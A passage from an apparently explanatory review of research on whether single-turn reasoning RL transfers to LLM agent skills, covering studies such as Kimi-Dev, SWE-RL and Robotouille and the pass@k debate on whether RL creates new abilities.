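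*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on past bug fixes. The model received a bug report and the full text of the relevant files, then wrote a patch. The training program never ran the patch. It gave a reward between 0 and 1 for how closely the text matched the patch the project's developers had accepted, or −1 for a badly formatted response. The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified in a pipeline that drew 500 patches per bug and used tests to choose one. The model also had to locate faulty files and write tests, which the RL had not covered, so some skills did transfer. But the pipeline's code determined each next step, so the score is weak evidence of how the model would do in an agent loop.

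Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, tested their model in both settings. They started from a pretrained 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained it in three stages:

1. further pretraining, called mid-training, on about 150 billion tokens, largely from GitHub;
2. supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1;
3. single-turn RL on writing patches and tests, with a reward of 1 or 0 depending on what happened when the program ran them.

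They then fine-tuned the model on 5,016 recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working as an agent. The model solved 48.6% of the problems in one attempt as an agent, without any multi-turn RL. It had solved 48.0% in the pipeline, with one patch and one test per problem.

To find out which stage had helped, Yang and colleagues gave the same agent fine-tuning to the original model and to the model after each stage. The original model needed all 5,016 recordings to reach its best score, while the model after RL needed only 100 to match it. Little of this difference came from RL. With 200 recordings, the mid-trained model was about level with the model after RL. The model from just before RL did about as well as the one after it in most conditions, and did better with no agent fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues suggest that RL may have fitted the model too closely to the pipeline's format.

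RL had a clearer effect on long attempts. After fine-tuning on all the recordings, the model trained with RL kept solving more problems beyond 70 turns. The original model levelled off at about 50 turns, and the other two versions at about 60 and 70. Yang and colleagues think habits of reflection from long chains of thought may carry over to long interactions.

They also counted how many problems each model had solved when it first finished a fix, before it reran the tests. Over three runs, the original model had solved 484 by that point and another 94 by the end. The model with all three stages had solved 605 and then another 113. So 121 of the 140 extra successes came from better first fixes, which is what the model practised in single-turn training.

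*Kimi-Dev* isn't a pure case of training without agent data, though. Its mid-training data included 20 billion tokens of synthetic examples with reasoning and agent interactions. The model was trained on these four times, so they made up more than half of the 150 billion mid-training tokens.

### Learning an agent's job one step at a time

In *Training Task Reasoning LLM Agents for Multi-turn Task Planning*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on individual steps of a longer task. They used Robotouille, a simulated kitchen in which a burger takes up to 10 actions, a cheeseburger up to 15 and a double cheeseburger up to 23. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model play the game first and kept about 100 of its shortest successful games for each recipe. Each step in those games became a single-turn problem in which the small model was given the state of the kitchen and had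 to choose the next action. Matching Llama's action earned 90% of the reward, and using the right format earned the rest.

A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from these games through supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. It then played full games in ten new kitchens, with three trials. The table gives the percentage of games each model completed.

| Model | Burger | Cheeseburger | Double cheeseburger |
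|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 53 | 73 | 20 |
| Qwen, 14 billion, no training on the game | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion, supervised fine-tuning | 30 | 57 | 13 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion, supervised fine-tuning and GRPO | 73 | 70 | 30 |

The last two rows show that single-turn RL helped on all three recipes. This comparison is fairer than the one Hu and colleagues emphasise, in which their model beat a Qwen model almost ten times its size, because the larger model had never practised the game. Gains from single-turn RL are plausible because small improvements compound. If a recipe needs ten correct actions in a row, raising the accuracy of each action from 89% to 97% raises the chance of finishing from 31% to 74%.

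The paper also contains a theorem about this transfer. Let P be the probability of finishing in the fewest possible turns, and n the number of turns that the shortest route still needs. Then

P after training ≥ P before training − 4δn.

The theorem assumes that there is exactly one shortest route to the goal. It also assumes that every state the model encounters in use has a counterpart in the training data with the same correct action, and that the model's action probabilities in the two states differ by at most δ. Finally, it assumes that GRPO has reached a stable endpoint. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) proved that the success rate at that endpoint is higher than the starting model's, and the theorem relies on this result.

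This guarantee is too weak to prove that single-turn training helps. Even with a δ of 0.01, it allows the success rate to fall by 40 percentage points when ten turns are left. In the first version of the paper (2025), Hu and colleagues claimed a guaranteed improvement, but they assumed that gains on the expert's states would extend to every other state, which was most of what they needed to prove. The scores are better evidence than either theorem.

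Training transferred only from harder recipes to easier ones. The model trained on double cheeseburgers completed 50% of the burger games and 37% of the cheeseburger games, but the model trained on burgers completed none of the harder recipes. Wang and Ammanabrolu, who trained agents with multi-turn RL, report more promising transfer from simple environments to complex ones. They used different tasks, though, so the better transfer may not be due to multi-turn training.

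The kitchen problems also came from games an agent had played. Hu and colleagues therefore show that a model can learn an agent's job without interacting with anything, provided another agent has already done the interacting. Practising maths might help a model much less with running a kitchen.

### When to stop thinking and when to try something else

Long reasoning can hurt performance when a model could act and observe the result instead. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) examined 4,018 attempts at software tasks and scored each for overthinking, meaning a preference for internal reasoning over interaction. Reasoning models scored nearly three times as high as other models, and attempts with higher scores succeeded less often. But hard bugs may cause both long deliberation and failure, and the reasoning models differed from the others in more than their RL. Success also fell more steeply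 as overthinking scores rose in models without reasoning training.

Single-turn training also gives a model no practice at responding to being told its answer was wrong. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) calls models after single-turn RL "effective solvers but poor revisers". In nearly 70% of the cases it examined, the model gave the same wrong answer over several turns. One 0.5-billion-parameter model gave different answers 34.0% of the time before GRPO and 24.3% afterwards.

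*Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion. In its experiments, single-turn training worked well in both single-turn and multi-turn tests, while multi-turn training made single-turn reasoning worse. Both results could be true. For example, a model that gets 50% of problems right at first and then corrects a fifth of its mistakes reaches 60%, which is still below a model that gets 65% right at first and never corrects anything. The paper also limits its conclusion to tasks where the model has all the information from the start, which is rarely true of an agent exploring a website.

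In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied what interaction adds by comparing a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after multi-turn GRPO on a grid game and on programming over several turns. They put both models in the same situations and scored individual actions. They also created situations in which the previous action had been a mistake.

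| Measure | Grid game (%) | Programming (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Situations where the trained model acted better | 42.8 | 46.8 |
| The same, just after a mistake | 65.7 | 67.3 |
| Tasks completed after a mistake, before RL | 38.6 | 22.9 |
| Tasks completed after a mistake, after RL | 51.3 | 38.5 |

Multi-turn RL made the model better at recovering, but its ordinary actions were no better and on average slightly worse. Its advantage over the original model shrank when it had only a few turns, and on some tasks the original model did better.

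Together with the kitchen results, this suggests that single-turn training improves individual steps, while models learn to recover from mistakes through interaction. *Kimi-Dev* fits this pattern fairly well, since most of its gain came from better first fixes. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly reports that, after single-step RL, a model chose single steps accurately but favoured certain kinds of action too strongly for long tasks, so its developers added multi-turn RL.

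But these studies use different models and tasks, so the division is a hypothesis. A direct test would train one copy of a model with reasoning RL and another with agentic RL, then compare them on agent tasks. Zhu and colleagues did not train a reasoning-only copy, and the comparison in *AgentMath* covered only maths.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

If RL mostly makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably, an agent's skills must come largely from earlier training. Researchers study this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

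In a hypothetical test, half the problems are easy and half are hard. Before RL, a model solves each easy problem in 40% of attempts and each hard one in 5%. RL raises the success rate on easy problems to 90% but cuts it to 0.5% on hard ones, because the model now relies on methods that suit easy problems.

| Attempts per problem | Solved before RL (%) | Solved after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 | 45.3 |
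| 10 | 69.8 | 52.4 |
| 100 | 99.7 | 69.7 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 99.7 |

RL doubles accuracy on a single attempt, but the trained model solves fewer problems than the original model when each gets 10 or 100 attempts. With 1,000 attempts, the trained model solves almost as many, because RL made solutions to hard problems rarer but did not eliminate them.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models when they compared several before and after single-turn RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version with up to 128 attempts at each problem.

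Lucky guesses could produce such a result, so Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for the hardest questions that the models had solved. On a set of school-level problems, the original model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They conclude that current RL doesn't create new ways of reasoning, but that training on a stronger model's answers can. They suggest that multi-turn interaction might help RL overcome this limit.

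Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, defend RL by looking at the reasoning instead of the answers. They assume that a correct chain of thought is more likely than an incorrect one to lead to a right answer. Under that assumption, GRPO makes correct chains more likely, just as it reinforces checking when checking raises the success rate. But this works only if the model already writes some correct chains, which is compatible with Yue and colleagues' findings. The dispute continued with *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), whose full title ends "Beyond the Base Model".

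Tool use may be different. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 200 questions that it could answer by searching a small collection of texts. They then gave the original and trained models 64 attempts at each of 300 test problems, with up to five rounds of search.

| Type of problem (100 of each) | Solved before RL | Solved after RL | Newly solved | No longer solved |
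|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths without tools | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues interpret the last row as evidence that training expanded what the agent can do, because the trained model's lead grew with the number of attempts. But the counts are small. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. Pooling the two search categories gives a split of ten to two, and one at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Also, a model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 53% chance of failing all 64, so the original model may have been able to solve some of the "new" problems.

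Their explanation is that RL shifts probability among strategies the model already had and adds few new ones. Yue and colleagues say much the same about maths, but the two papers draw opposite conclusions about capability.

The distinction between reliability and ability also becomes less clear in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 40% of the time completes ten steps in a row about once in 10,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it does so about a third of the time. RL has only made each step more reliable, but anyone using the agent would say that it can now do something it couldn't do before. Zhu and colleagues found some evidence for this: the original model gave the trained model's individual actions only a slightly lower probability than its own, but whole successful attempts were far more probable under the trained model. (Models generally assign higher probability to their own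 text, which explains part of this.)

Even if RL mainly strengthens existing abilities, it could turn a poor agent into a competent one. Most of the agent's skills would then come from pretraining. RL on maths would strengthen general skills such as checking, while agentic RL would strengthen recovering from mistakes and using search results. If RL also creates new abilities, more of the agent's skills would come from the training tasks, and a model trained only on maths would be less likely to have the abilities that come from interaction.

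### The comparison with pretraining

Reasoning training does make models better at agent tasks, though unevenly. That is a poor reason to call reasoning RL agent training, because pretraining improves agent performance too. A model can't repair software through a terminal unless it has learned what code and commands look like, and it learns most of that by predicting text. In *Kimi-Dev*, mid-training helped later agent work at least as clearly as RL did. Even without the synthetic agent examples in the mid-training data, developers would expect training on millions of bug fixes to make a model a better software agent, but few people would call that agent training.

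One could narrow the argument by counting only training that improves skills specific to agents, such as recovering from errors or deciding when to stop and act. Pretraining on ordinary text would then contribute less, but the case for reasoning RL would also weaken. Reasoning RL seems to have helped *Kimi-Dev* make use of more turns, but other models became more likely to repeat a wrong answer after it.

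Another reply is that reasoning RL selects outputs by their results, whereas pretraining only imitates. This difference is real, despite the similarities between GRPO and filtered supervised learning. But the argument then depends on how the training works, not on whether it transfers to agent tasks. A model trained by RL on maths would then count as having had agent training even if it became no better at using tools.

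Fine-tuning on recordings of agents is an awkward case for both replies. In *Kimi-Dev*, the model learned to work in an agent loop by imitating 5,016 recordings, without interacting with anything during that stage. Many developers would probably still call this agent training because of what the recordings contain. That standard would also include the kitchen problems, although each has a single turn, but not R1-Zero's maths problems.
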